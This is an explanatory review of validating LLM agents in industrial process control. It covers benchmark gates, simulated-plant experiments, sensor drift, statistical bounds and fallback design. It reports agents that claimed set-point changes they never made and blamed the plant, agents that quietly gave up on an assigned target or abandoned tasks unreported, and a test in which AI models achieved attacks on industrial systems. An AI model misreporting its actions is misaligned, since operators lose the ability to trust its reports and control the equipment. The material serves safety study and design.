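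*ADMITBench* turns these gates into a benchmark for industrial advice from language models. It scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a cooling failure correctly and still recommend something dangerous. A proposal that fails any gate gets no score. Without this rule, a proposal with perfect marks for everything except its physical consequences would score 0.70 out of 1 under the benchmark's weights, even if the action might burst a vessel.

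The benchmark also distinguishes three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing actions for a person to approve, and acting within fixed limits. The level can drop during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but the agent can't raise it by claiming the situation is urgent. Holding, verifying and escalating all count as valid actions. One case in the distillation profile requires the agent to escalate the problem to someone with more authority instead of handling it itself.

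So far *ADMITBench* covers two simulated processes, and its white paper reports no results for any model. The paper also warns that the gates are only as reliable as the plant description they use. If a rule in that description is wrong, a validator can still apply it exactly as written and reach the wrong decision.

### The OperAItor experiment

Vyas and Mercangöz compared all these types of check on their simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor and then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional controllers, 22 alarms, and five pumps that each have a spare. Eleven independent interlocks protect the equipment, and six of them stop the whole plant. The interlocks read the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor can give the controllers wrong readings without affecting the interlocks.

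The agent works above all this. It can change targets within fixed ranges, reduce the feed, start a spare pump, request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't write to a valve directly or alter an interlock. Each proposal may contain up to three commands, and the agent gets up to four attempts per decision.

Ten of the 20 scenarios have one fault, and the others combine two or three. A fault that would stop the plant lasts until at least 10 minutes after the plant would have stopped without help. The agent therefore only has to keep the plant running until the fault disappears, and doesn't have to repair anything. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios.

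The table shows the number of stops in 20 scenarios and, in brackets, the average time per decision. "Rules" means ADMIT's gates T0 to T3, and "rules and twin" adds T4.

| Model | No validation | Model as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
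| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |

In the first four rows, the agent made one decision per fault episode and another only if a new top-priority alarm or pump failure occurred. In the last row, it could decide again every five minutes while the monitoring software detected a fault.

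### How much of the gain comes from validation?

For GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral, nearly all of the reduction in stops comes from the agent. Without validation, each model cut the number of stops from 18 to 7. Their 12 validated combinations ranged from 5 to 8 stops and averaged 6.8, so validation prevented about a sixth of a stop on average. The label "no validation" is slightly misleading, because the software still rejected unknown equipment and out-of-range targets, and the short list of permitted commands ruled out many bad proposals.

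The best result in those rows is five stops, for GPT-5 nano with rules, which is two fewer than without validation. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so this difference could be luck. Even if only two scenarios came out differently, both would favour the rules by chance one time in four.

The agent may contribute less than it appears to. Most configurations failed in seven scenarios, all with lost condenser cooling or a leaking drum. Of the 11 other scenarios that stop without an agent, eight include a failed pump with a working spare. Many real plants start a spare pump automatically, and the tutorial advises against using a language model where a simple rule base covers the problem. OperAItor compared its agents only with doing nothing, so its results don't show how they would perform against ordinary automation or a human operator.

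The other three scenarios are a better test of judgement. In these, a hydrogen vent loses capacity, a pressure sensor reads low, or both happen, and the faults take nearly three hours or more to stop the plant. No spare part solves them, so the agent has to find targets that suit both the reactor and the column.

Llama, the smallest of the four models, gained much more from the checks. Rules cut its stops from 13 to 7, which brought it level with models more than twice its size. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama without validation proposed nothing that the plant could carry out, but with rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. A validator can only block actions, so filling in ADMIT's form and reading the reasons for rejection probably steered the model towards a useful command. The ADMIT settings also used a language model for planning, so Vyas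 and Mercangöz credit the whole configuration rather than the gates alone.

Validation also helped more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, because more decisions gave the agent more chances to do harm. Without validation, the plant stopped in nine scenarios, compared with five with either the twin or the rules. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which made the controller drain it faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. With the twin, the agent reduced the feed and the demand for liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

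In another scenario, the hydrogen vent lost capacity, and the unvalidated agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant survived the fault itself but stopped about 50 minutes after the fault had gone, because the agent's changes had slowly emptied the same drum. (The two sets of runs also differ in how the software diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the frequency of decisions may not be the whole reason.)

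The model as judge performed worst. It worsened results for Llama and for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions, prevented one stop for GPT-5 nano in the main runs, and changed nothing for the other two models. It approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. *ADMITBench* doesn't let a language model decide whether a proposal passes its gates, and these results support that choice, at least for small models that judge their own work.

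### Why an exact simulation helped so little

OperAItor's twin was a perfect copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state, which is impossible with a real plant. Even so, with one decision per event, using the twin left the number of stops unchanged at seven for each of the three stronger models.

Part of the reason is that a validator can only choose among the actions an agent proposes. If all four attempts miss the right action, a better forecast won't help. A 30-minute forecast also can't show a stop that is three hours away. Some of the remaining scenarios may have had no good solution that the agent could carry out.

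The twin also accepted only 3% of GPT-5 nano's first proposals in the runs with repeated decisions, because it required a full recovery within the half hour. The configuration still worked because, after the last attempt, it could apply the best partial remedy if that was better than doing nothing. The judge and the ADMIT gates had no such option, so they withheld the command. ADMIT often rejected proposals for documentation faults, such as a missing procedural step or a reference to evidence that wasn't in the trusted log. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that a validator prevents many accidents.

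ADMIT's rules have gaps too. Vyas and Mercangöz tested them with 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible, and the gates blocked 12. Four of the 12 were attempts to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence, and two skipped procedural steps. The paper doesn't explain why the other eight got through.

Simulation is also slow. It took 117 of the 147 minutes that GPT-5 nano's configuration spent on decisions with the twin. With Mistral, a decision took 405 seconds on average. If the simulated plant had kept running during a decision of that length, nine seconds would have been left to detect a failed reflux pump and start the spare before the shutdown at 6.9 minutes.

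### When stopping is the right answer

Four of the seven hardest scenarios involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. The fault cuts the condenser's effectiveness to 20% of normal. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully provides at most about a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6) of the usual cooling at the same temperatures. Vapour then builds up and raises the pressure, while the drum below the condenser runs dry.

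Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether any single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits. They tried spare pumps, different feed rates, venting gas from the reactor, emergency cooling and new temperature targets for the column. None worked in any of the four cases, so their reference policy escalated. A combination of actions might still succeed, such as cutting the feed and the heat to the column together. The agents could propose up to three commands at once, but most of them failed in these cases too.

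If no recovery exists, an agent can at best help the plant shut down in an orderly way. OperAItor nevertheless counts every stop as a loss and, using illustrative prices, charges $20,000 for it. These charges make up $360,000 of the $399,000 that the faults cost without an agent, so the paper's savings mostly reflect how many stops the agent prevented. GPT-5 nano saved $233,000 without validation and $265,000 with rule-based validation.

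A stop is an economic loss, but it usually means the safety system has worked. The experiment therefore measures how well agents keep production going and does not directly estimate how often they would hurt someone. Fewer stops do improve safety indirectly, because they mean fewer demands on the interlocks. By the formula for low-demand functions, cutting the demands from 18 to 7 would cut the accident rate from such faults by about 60%. But this assumes that the agent causes no extra demands during normal operation, and OperAItor tested it only during faults.

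An agent rewarded for avoiding stops may also have a reason to keep a failing plant running too long. OperAItor's agents can't do much damage this way because they have no access to the interlocks.

### Which mistakes a retry can fix

The earlier fault-recovery study by Vyas and colleagues used simpler systems: mixing tanks and a cooled reactor. The monitoring software identified the fault for the agent, and the validator simulated each proposal and checked the result against fixed criteria. If the reactor agent reached its limit of five retries, a fallback took over. The researchers counted those runs as failures even if the fallback kept the plant going.

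On the mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and never needed a correction. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of the 60. Its results for the five faults add up to only 41 of 50, so its 60-run total seems to include ten runs without a fault. The published recovery rates imply that about 45 of GPT-4o-mini's runs needed at least one correction and that 36 of these succeeded. Without retries, it would have succeeded in only about 15 runs.

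The model's remaining failures came from adding things that nobody had asked for. It always switched on the equipment that the plan required, but when a pump was wearing out, it kept switching on that pump too, and half of those runs failed. When a sensor was faulty, it often planned a detour around a route that was still usable.

On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The models differed most when a cooling valve had stuck nearly closed. With retries, GPT-4.1-mini found safe targets in all ten of these runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and retrying never helped it. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects one-off mistakes but can't make up for a model's misunderstanding of the fault.

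OperAItor supports the same conclusion. The researchers reran six cases that GPT-5 nano had failed, this time with more information about the plant, and also tried the larger GPT-5 mini. Both models often kept proposing to draw more liquid from a drum that was running dry, even with detailed information about the control loops and the drum's level.

The studies also agree on a division of labour in which the language model proposes actions, fixed checks outside it decide whether to allow them, and an independent safety system backs up both. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Vyas and Mercangöz worked on all the studies, including *ADMITBench*. All the models tested were small. Today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes, which might leave a validator with fewer to catch, or with only those that are hardest to catch.

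### An independent test against conventional control

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares an agent with conventional control, a comparison that OperAItor lacks. The agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The main comparison was with model predictive control, a standard industrial method that uses a mathematical model to plan ahead.

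The agent was better than the predictive controller at moving the column to new targets away from its normal operating point, where the controller's simplified model fits badly. The agent's accumulated error on these moves was at most about 36% of the controller's. But when the task was to hold the column at its target despite disturbances, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. Rosenthal recommends predictive control by default, with an agent only where the plant needs a new plan. A second model, from NVIDIA, also failed to handle disturbances, but its results couldn't confirm the advantage on new targets.

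Rosenthal's validator, or "gate", simulates the column for 30 minutes and tests the result against nine limits. If a proposal breaks one, the column keeps the last target that the gate accepted. The agent sometimes gave up on its assigned purity. In the worst cases, the gate reduced the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, though the column still settled slightly off target. The gate caught only the later steps of this drift, because the early ones looked harmless on their own. A one-line change to the prompt cut the share of runs in which the agent gave up on its assigned purity from six in ten to none.

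Across 250 experimental settings, the gate intervened 590 times. In 534 of these, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a sensible proposal could count as a violation. At one operating point, the gate blocked the agent's first target every time. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, some of which must be among the 534 if both counts come from the same runs. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the production target, the safety limits and the gate's rule together.

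## What happens when sensor readings, models or instructions are wrong?

Safety filters and validators depend on measurements, which can be wrong. A timber kiln, for example, dries boards with warm air and lets moist air out through vents. If the air gets too dry, the surface of a board shrinks faster than its core, and the wood cracks. If the humidity sensor reads too high, the controller opens the vents to bring the reading down. This dries the air too much, and any check that uses the same sensor will approve every step.

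### Which errors can engineers bound in advance?

| Source of error | Example in the kiln | Can engineers bound it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true humidity | Yes, by testing the sensor |
| Gradual sensor drift | The reading rises by 0.1 points an hour | Yes, between calibrations, if they know how fast the sensor can drift |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A species of timber that the model has never dealt with | Only within the range they have tested |
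| Changes in the plant | A worn fan moves less air | Partly, if they measure the plant again regularly |
| False model output | The agent reports opening a vent that is still closed | They can limit the size of a command, but not what the agent claims |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone alters a reading or an instruction | No, but they can limit what the agent is able to do |

Noise and drift need different remedies because averaging reduces noise but not drift. If readings scatter by about 1 percentage point around the true humidity, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only about 0.1 points. But a sensor that drifts upward by 0.1 points an hour reads 4.8 points too high after two days, however many readings the software averages.

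At that rate of drift, daily calibration keeps the error below 2.4 points and weekly calibration keeps it below 17. However, a sensor may drift faster outside its rated conditions. In WOODWEB's *Electronic RH sensors*, a discussion on a woodworking trade forum, one user complains that humidity sensors go out of calibration when a kiln exceeds their rated temperature. This is only an anecdote, but the fault it describes could affect every sensor in the kiln at once.

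An AI model can also become less accurate because new data differ from its training data, for example after a change to the production process. CISA calls this "model drift". A model that has drifted may misinterpret readings even when the sensors are working correctly.

### The drifting sensor in the RISE kiln

The research institute RISE tested how AI agents cope with a drifting sensor. According to Elektroniktidningen, the agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor's readings gradually became wrong, none of the tested models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

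The published account doesn't name the models, describe their tools or give the number of runs, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often. It is also unclear whether the agents had any other measurement that could have revealed the fault. With a single sensor and nothing to compare it with, no model could reliably distinguish drift from a real change in moisture. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, points out that an agent's tools determine both how much it can observe and how much damage it can do.

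RISE is working on ways to give agents more information about each measurement, such as the sensor's location, the unit and the range of reasonable values. A temperature of 50°C is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. This information would help an agent notice an absurd reading, but readings from a slowly drifting sensor can stay within the reasonable range for a long time. The project behind the test runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), so more detailed results may follow.

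Some evidence from a real plant suggests that such descriptions help. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested four language models on records from a Korean plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant mostly operates below about 5% relative humidity, where its humidity sensors are unreliable, and one of its dew-point sensors reads too high. The agents received a long text about the sensors and their known faults, how the machines are connected, and lessons from past incidents.

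Across nine tasks, agents avoided the most tempting wrong conclusion in 80.2% of trials with the text, compared with 60.5% without it. With so few tasks, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percentage points. In the three tasks whose answers the text contained, the share rose by 45 to 70 points. In two tasks based on incidents that the text didn't cover, it rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. Describing known faults therefore helps agents recognise them, but it may not help with new faults, such as a sensor that started to drift last week.

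A false reading doesn't always do much harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) compared a simulated building controller's decisions with the ones it would have made using true values. The decisions differed 1.2% of the time without drift and 7.0% of the time at eight times the normal drift, but energy use rose by only about 0.01 kWh per control interval and comfort hardly changed. Controllers designed to filter readings or allow for faults did slightly worse, with 8.6% of decisions differing. A building that gets a little too warm can be cooled again, but some physical damage, such as a cracked board, can't be reversed.

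### How other measurements expose a false reading

The most direct way to catch a false reading is to install more than one sensor. If two humidity sensors read 60% and 67%, at least one must be wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If a third sensor reads 61%, the controller can use that middle value and flag the 67% sensor for inspection.

Checking sensors against each other fails if they share an error. Suppose the true humidity is 60%, but an overheated kiln makes three identical sensors read 66%, 67% and 67%. The readings agree, so the controller accepts them. A different type of measurement would be less likely to share the fault. RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln* describes a project that used a thermal camera to measure moisture in the timber itself. Swedish kilns rarely have online moisture probes because workers would have to attach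 and remove them for every batch.

Physical laws provide another check. Water that leaves the timber has to leave the kiln, apart from small changes in the moisture of the air inside. Suppose scales under the boards show that the timber is losing 200 kilograms of water an hour, but the humidity and airflow sensors at the vents imply 260. If each figure can be off by at most 10 kilograms, normal error explains a gap of up to 20, so a gap of 60 means that something is wrong, which could be the humidity sensor, the airflow sensor, the scales or a leak. An error that shifts the balance by less than 20 kilograms may go unnoticed.

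A state estimator makes a similar comparison continuously. It predicts the next reading from a model of the process and then corrects its estimate:

residual = reading − prediction

new estimate = prediction + K × residual.

The gain K sets how much weight the estimator gives the sensor relative to the model. Noise makes the residuals scatter around zero, while a faulty sensor tends to push them in one direction.

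But slow drift can pull the estimate with it. Suppose the model predicts every hourly change in humidity perfectly, K is 0.2, and the sensor drifts by 0.1 points an hour. The residual settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 points, which is hard to see in noise of 1 point. After two days, the reading is 4.8 points too high and the estimate is 4.4 points too high. Averaging the residuals over those two days would reveal the drift, but by then the boards may have cracked. An estimator that can also calculate the humidity level from the heater, the vents and the weight of the load should catch the drift sooner, because it has a fixed reference.

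The vent position is especially useful for detecting drift in the humidity sensor because the controller keeps the reading at exactly 60% by opening the vents further and further. An alarm on the humidity reading does not go off, but an alarm on unusual vent positions could detect the problem.

Calculated values may also be less independent than they look. At the plant that Joo and Kim studied, four derived quantities depend on the same assumed atmospheric pressure, and six depend on assumptions about two flow sensors. If a flow sensor is wrong, several of these quantities may be wrong in ways that agree with each other. They recorded these dependencies so that operators can see which values to recalculate, but none of their tasks tested whether this record helps an agent.

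Language models may be more useful for explaining an anomaly than for detecting one. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) first uses a statistical test to check whether performance has moved more than two standard deviations from its baseline, then uses a language model to identify possible causes, such as sensor drift or a worn bearing. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because, for a single normally distributed measurement, two standard deviations would cause a false alarm in about 4.5% of checks, or about 65 a day at one check a minute.

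### A bound from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose software predicts the final moisture content of each batch of boards, and workers then measure it. Each error is the size of the difference between the prediction and the measurement. After 99 batches, the 95th smallest error is the bound for a 95% probability. If that error is 1.2 percentage points and the next prediction is 10%, the range is 8.8% to 11.2%.

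To see why this works, add the next error to the 99 old ones. If all 100 could have occurred in any order with equal probability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the bound. In general, for n past errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the rank to use is

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

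The method works without any knowledge of how the software works, which makes it attractive for neural networks and language models. But strict guarantees require a lot of data. To limit misses to one in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 past errors, and with exactly 999, the bound is the largest of these. At two batches a week, collecting that many takes almost ten years.

The 95% is also an average. If nine batches in ten are pine and the rest are oak, the range could be right for 99% of the pine batches and only 59% of the oak batches. The method also sets no limit on how large the error can be when the true value falls outside the range.

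Exchangeability is the assumption that the errors could have occurred in any order. Drift violates this assumption because later errors tend to be larger. In the extreme case, every error is larger than the one before, so the next error exceeds all 99 earlier ones and the "95%" range misses every time.

An agent's own actions can also break exchangeability. If experienced operators chose the schedules for the 99 batches, the errors on those batches may be a poor guide to the errors on the unusual schedules an agent might try. An agent that chooses the schedule with the best predicted result also tends to pick a prediction that is too optimistic. If it compares 20 drying schedules, and each predicted range has an independent 5% chance of missing the actual result, there is a 64% chance that at least one range misses.

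Adaptive versions adjust the range after each result. One common rule is

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (0.05 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last range failed to contain the true value and 0 if it did contain it. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one miss. If α starts at 0.05 and the range becomes unlimited whenever α reaches zero, the average miss rate over T predictions can differ from 5% by at most 96/T.

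This rule restores the long-run average even if the sensor drifts or the plant changes. It doesn't restore the 95% chance for the next batch, and the misses may cluster just after a change, when they matter most. Guaranteeing an average within 1 percentage point of the target takes 9,600 predictions, which is less than a week at one a minute but 92 years at two batches a week. The rule also needs the true outcome each time. If the drifting sensor's moisture reading is used as the true outcome, the errors may look small, which keeps the range too narrow.

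In their survey, Du and Chan call for a bound on a language model's errors. Conformal prediction could provide such a bound for wrong settings only if engineers knew the ideal setting in each past case and future cases resembled the past ones. The method is useful for routine predictions, but both conditions are hardest to meet for rare accidents.

### Faults that are missing from the records

Many industrial assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds similar past cases and adds them to the model's prompt. This works poorly for a fault that has never happened before. The slides *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* (Yoshimura and Nonaka, 2026) describe a pilot at the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin that ran into this problem. Yoshimura and Nonaka both work for Hitachi, which developed the system and now sells a product based on this work.

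The first version combined a general-purpose language model with manuals and maintenance records. It could handle familiar refrigerant leaks. When refrigerant flowed too slowly, it detected a blockage but couldn't locate it. When a cylinder received too much refrigerant, a fault missing from the records, the system wrongly diagnosed a sensor fault. An operator who recalibrated that sensor would have left the real fault in place and might have introduced a new one.

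Hitachi then converted the plant's design diagrams into a map of its components and connections. The new version uses this map and an established accident-analysis method to trace how each part could have contributed to the failure. In one case, a cylinder received 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. The old version pointed to a valve as a possible cause but didn't identify which one, while the new version listed specific valves to check.

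According to Yoshimura and Nonaka, recall, the share of the experts' answers that appeared in the system's output, rose from 67% to 90%. Recall doesn't penalise wrong suggestions, so a system that listed every valve in the plant would also score well. The slides don't give the number of cases or a separate result for new faults. The comparison changed both the diagrams and the method of analysis, so it can't show which mattered more.

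The evidence suggests that design diagrams help the system diagnose faults that are new to the records but involve known components. This is narrower than Hitachi's claim that the system can handle "even unknown failures". The system could still make a wrong diagnosis if, for example, nobody added a temporary hose to the drawings. Yoshimura and Nonaka list old diagrams and missing information as barriers to deployment. The agent only gives its diagnosis to a maintenance worker, who may catch the mistake.

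Agents can also miss a fault that is in the records. One incident at Joo and Kim's plant began when a humidity reading stuck at 0% set off a series of shutdowns. The agents earned full marks for identifying the stuck reading when the prompt included the lesson from that incident, but a third of the marks when the lesson was only in a searchable journal. Across the two incidents in this comparison, they used the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials. Putting a safety-critical lesson in the prompt is therefore better than relying on the agent to look for it.

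### Agents that report things they have not done

Joo and Kim also let agents change one set point on the live plant. In 12 of 14 runs, the agents brought the humidity or temperature into its target range. A fixed safety layer checked each command and refused 25 of 61. Of those refusals, 15 were because the agent had chosen the wrong set point. The agents didn't know in advance which set point they were allowed to change, so some refusals were to be expected.

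The agents' reports were much less reliable than their results. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, agents reported set-point changes that they had never made. In one run, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes. For four of them, it gave values it claimed to have read back. When it twice found that the set point hadn't changed, it attributed this to the plant.

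Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the information it had received that turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant's readings every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that judged the claims, but the other judge gave very similar results for each run. Including current readings in every prompt and asking again when the agent skipped a tool call seemed to reduce GLM-5.2's share of unsupported claims from 47–59% to 31–38%, though the runs with these changes were also shorter.

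An operator should therefore rely on the control system's record of commands and measured values, not on the agent's account. At this plant, the safety layer wrote each accepted value, read it back and logged the result.

Monitoring the agent's own behaviour catches some of these failures. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested lightweight monitors that look for unusual patterns in an agent's steps. A check for unfinished tasks caught all seven cases in which an agent had given up without reporting it, but the monitors caught only one of three fabricated results. Dubey concludes that detecting a false but plausible value requires an outside reference, as it does with a drifting sensor. Returning to an earlier step and running the agent again repaired 45% of failures, but a plant can't always return to an earlier state.

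### Would the agent do the same thing twice?

A test result is more useful if the agent behaves the same way next time. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that variation also comes from the servers that run the model, the information in its prompt, and the responses of its tools. One different token can lead to a different tool call and then a different action.

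*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often models gave distinct outputs to identical prompts. The share of distinct outputs was as low as 9% at temperature zero and reached 100% at 0.7. The prompts were single questions, not long tasks with tools. Outputs can also differ in wording but recommend the same action, as with "open the vent" and "the vent should be opened". For physical equipment, a more useful test would count how often the proposed command changes, and how often the change crosses a safety limit.

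Joo and Kim found large differences between batches of runs on the same diagnosis task. With the same incident record in the prompt, agents scored 0.745 in one batch and 0.571 in another, so the researchers compared results only within a batch. A company that tests an agent once before and once after a change could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

Replacing the model can make a bigger difference. When Joo and Kim's agents had to look up facts about the plant with query tools, GLM-5.2 used the tools in all 27 trials and scored 0.911, while EXAONE-4.5-33B used them in only 2 of 27 and scored 0.486. These are different models rather than versions of one, but they show that a replacement may not use the tools the old model relied on. GPT-4.1-mini handled the simulated reactor's stuck valve far better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, but an update could just as well make an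 agent worse.

Few tests seem to repeat the same tasks on physical equipment before and after a model update. Vyas and colleagues list managing models over their lifetime among the main constraints on deployment. A plant can keep a fixed version of its model and test any new version on a set of past incidents, running each several times, before accepting it. Keeping a version fixed is easier with an open-weight model on the plant's own computers, because an outside provider can't change or withdraw it.

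### Wrong instructions and deliberate manipulation

Text can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. One of Joo and Kim's tasks used a humidity measurement whose label suggested the wrong location. An outdated shift log or a mistyped target can also mislead an agent. Engineers can reduce such mistakes by checking labels against the plant and rejecting targets outside a fixed range, but a wrong target within the range will still be accepted.

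Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle because an attacker can choose the input that does the most damage. Altered text can carry false instructions, altered images can hide an object or show one that isn't there, and altered sensor data can make a dangerous state look normal. CISA warns that manipulation of an AI system's data, models or software can produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that frontier AI models achieved all eight attack objectives in Booz Allen's isolated industrial laboratory.

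A conformal range offers little protection against an attacker, who can make the next batch unlike the past ones. Redundant sensors help only if the attacker can't alter enough of them to outvote the rest, and altering that many may be easy if they all share one network. A physical balance check is harder to evade, because the attacker has to make the false values for weight, airflow and humidity consistent with each other.

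CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At the kiln, a worker could weigh a sample board or look for cracks. Faster processes leave no time for these checks, so they depend on command limits and an independent automatic shutdown that the attacker can't reach.

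## How does the system stay safe when the agent or its connection fails?

An agent can also stop responding because its provider's servers go down, a digger cuts a cable or the software crashes. This is easier to detect than a wrong answer, but something else then has to take control of the equipment before the process reaches a limit.

Suppose an AI agent in a distant data centre controls the pumps that fill a town's water tower. It sets a new pumping rate every ten minutes, aiming to fill the tower at night, when electricity is cheap. At 2 a.m. the connection fails while the pumps are running fast.

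### Four stages of resilience

*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, treats resilience as a property of the whole system, including its users. Engineers can divide the response to a failure into detection, containment, reduced operation and recovery, and measure each stage separately.

Detection time runs from the failure to the first response. Many systems detect failures with a heartbeat, a short signal that software sends at fixed intervals. If the agent's software sends one every 10 seconds and the pump controller reacts after three missed signals, detection takes 20 to 30 seconds. But a heartbeat only shows that the software is running. An agent can keep sending it on time while choosing absurd pumping rates, so the controller has to check the rates too.

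Containment limits how much equipment a failure affects. If one agent runs 20 water towers, a lost connection affects all of them at once. The town still has water, but pays more for electricity, if each tower's own controller can work without the agent. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, warns that an error in one agent can spread to others that depend on it and recommends mapping these dependencies in advance.

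During reduced operation, the system keeps its essential functions and gives up others, which engineers call graceful degradation. Bagchi and colleagues argue for "just good enough" recovery, which keeps safety-critical functions available when full service is impossible. The town needs pressure at its hydrants and hospital, but watering gardens can wait. Engineers should measure the lowest level of service as well as the total loss. Five hours at 80% of the normal supply and one hour with no water both lose an hour's supply, but the hour without water is much more dangerous because fire hoses have no pressure and dirty water can seep into leaking pipes.

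Recovery lasts until normal operation resumes, which can take much longer than restarting the software. If the water level in the tower has dropped by 2 metres and the pumps can raise it by 0.25 metres an hour, refilling takes eight hours. The agent also needs fresh measurements before it resumes, because its last plan dates from 2 a.m. Xing and Lin suggest returning agents to an earlier safe state after an error, which can restore the agent's memory but not the tower's water level.

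A system that survives one disruption may not survive the next. According to Bagchi and colleagues, Ukraine improved its power grid after a cyberattack in 2015, and the grid at first withstood the war without large-scale blackouts. After coordinated attacks in 2024 and 2025, it had only about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity.

### Choosing a fallback

When the agent stops responding, the pump controller can hold the last command, return to conventional control, hand control to a person, or shut the pumps down. Each choice is dangerous in some situations.

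| Fallback | Danger at the water tower | Danger in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The pumps keep running until the tower overflows | The steering angle stays the same when the road bends |
| Return to conventional control | The controller fills a tower that the agent was keeping low because of a crack | Cruise control keeps the speed but doesn't respond to a red light |
| Hand over to a person | One night operator receives alarms from 20 towers at once | The passenger is asleep |
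| Shut down | The hydrants run dry during a fire | The car stops in the middle lane of a fast road |

Holding the last command works best for short gaps in slow processes. If the tower has 1 metre of room left and the level rises 0.25 metres an hour, the old command is safe for at most four hours. Having each command expire after, say, one hour leaves a comfortable margin.

Conventional control is usually the best long-term fallback because it can run on site and engineers know how it behaves, although a verified controller with a proven recoverable region is stronger still. Someone has to keep the conventional controller's settings up to date while the agent is in charge. The switch also has to be gradual because a sudden change in pump speed, for example, can cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe.

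A person can handle situations nobody programmed for, if there is time. Shutting down suits equipment that is harmless when stopped and that nothing else depends on, such as a saw.

Designers can use these choices in sequence. The pump controller might hold the last rate for ten minutes, then switch to simple level control and alert the operator, and stop the pumps only if the tower is about to overflow. CISA recommends that plants have a failsafe that returns AI-enabled processes to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners decide in advance how poor an AI system's output must get before they stop using the system. It also recommends that the plant's safety and incident procedures include plans for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

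### Why two agents can fail together

The town could also install a second agent as a backup, but a shared cause can disable both agents, as it can two boiler trips. Suppose each agent is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down with probability 0.0001, or about 53 minutes a year. If p is the probability that one agent is down and β is the share of failures with a common cause, here 10%, the probability that both are down is approximately

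βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011.

Both agents would be down at the same time for about 9.5 hours a year, 11 times as long as if their failures were independent. Shared causes account for almost all of this time, so adding a third agent with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 8.8 hours. Keeping two agents but halving the proportion of failures that have a shared cause would reduce it to about 5.2 hours.

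The 10% is only an illustration, and the real proportion depends on what the agents have in common. If both use the same model, the proportion could be close to 100% for misread situations. Using models from different companies should help, although the models may have learned from similar data.

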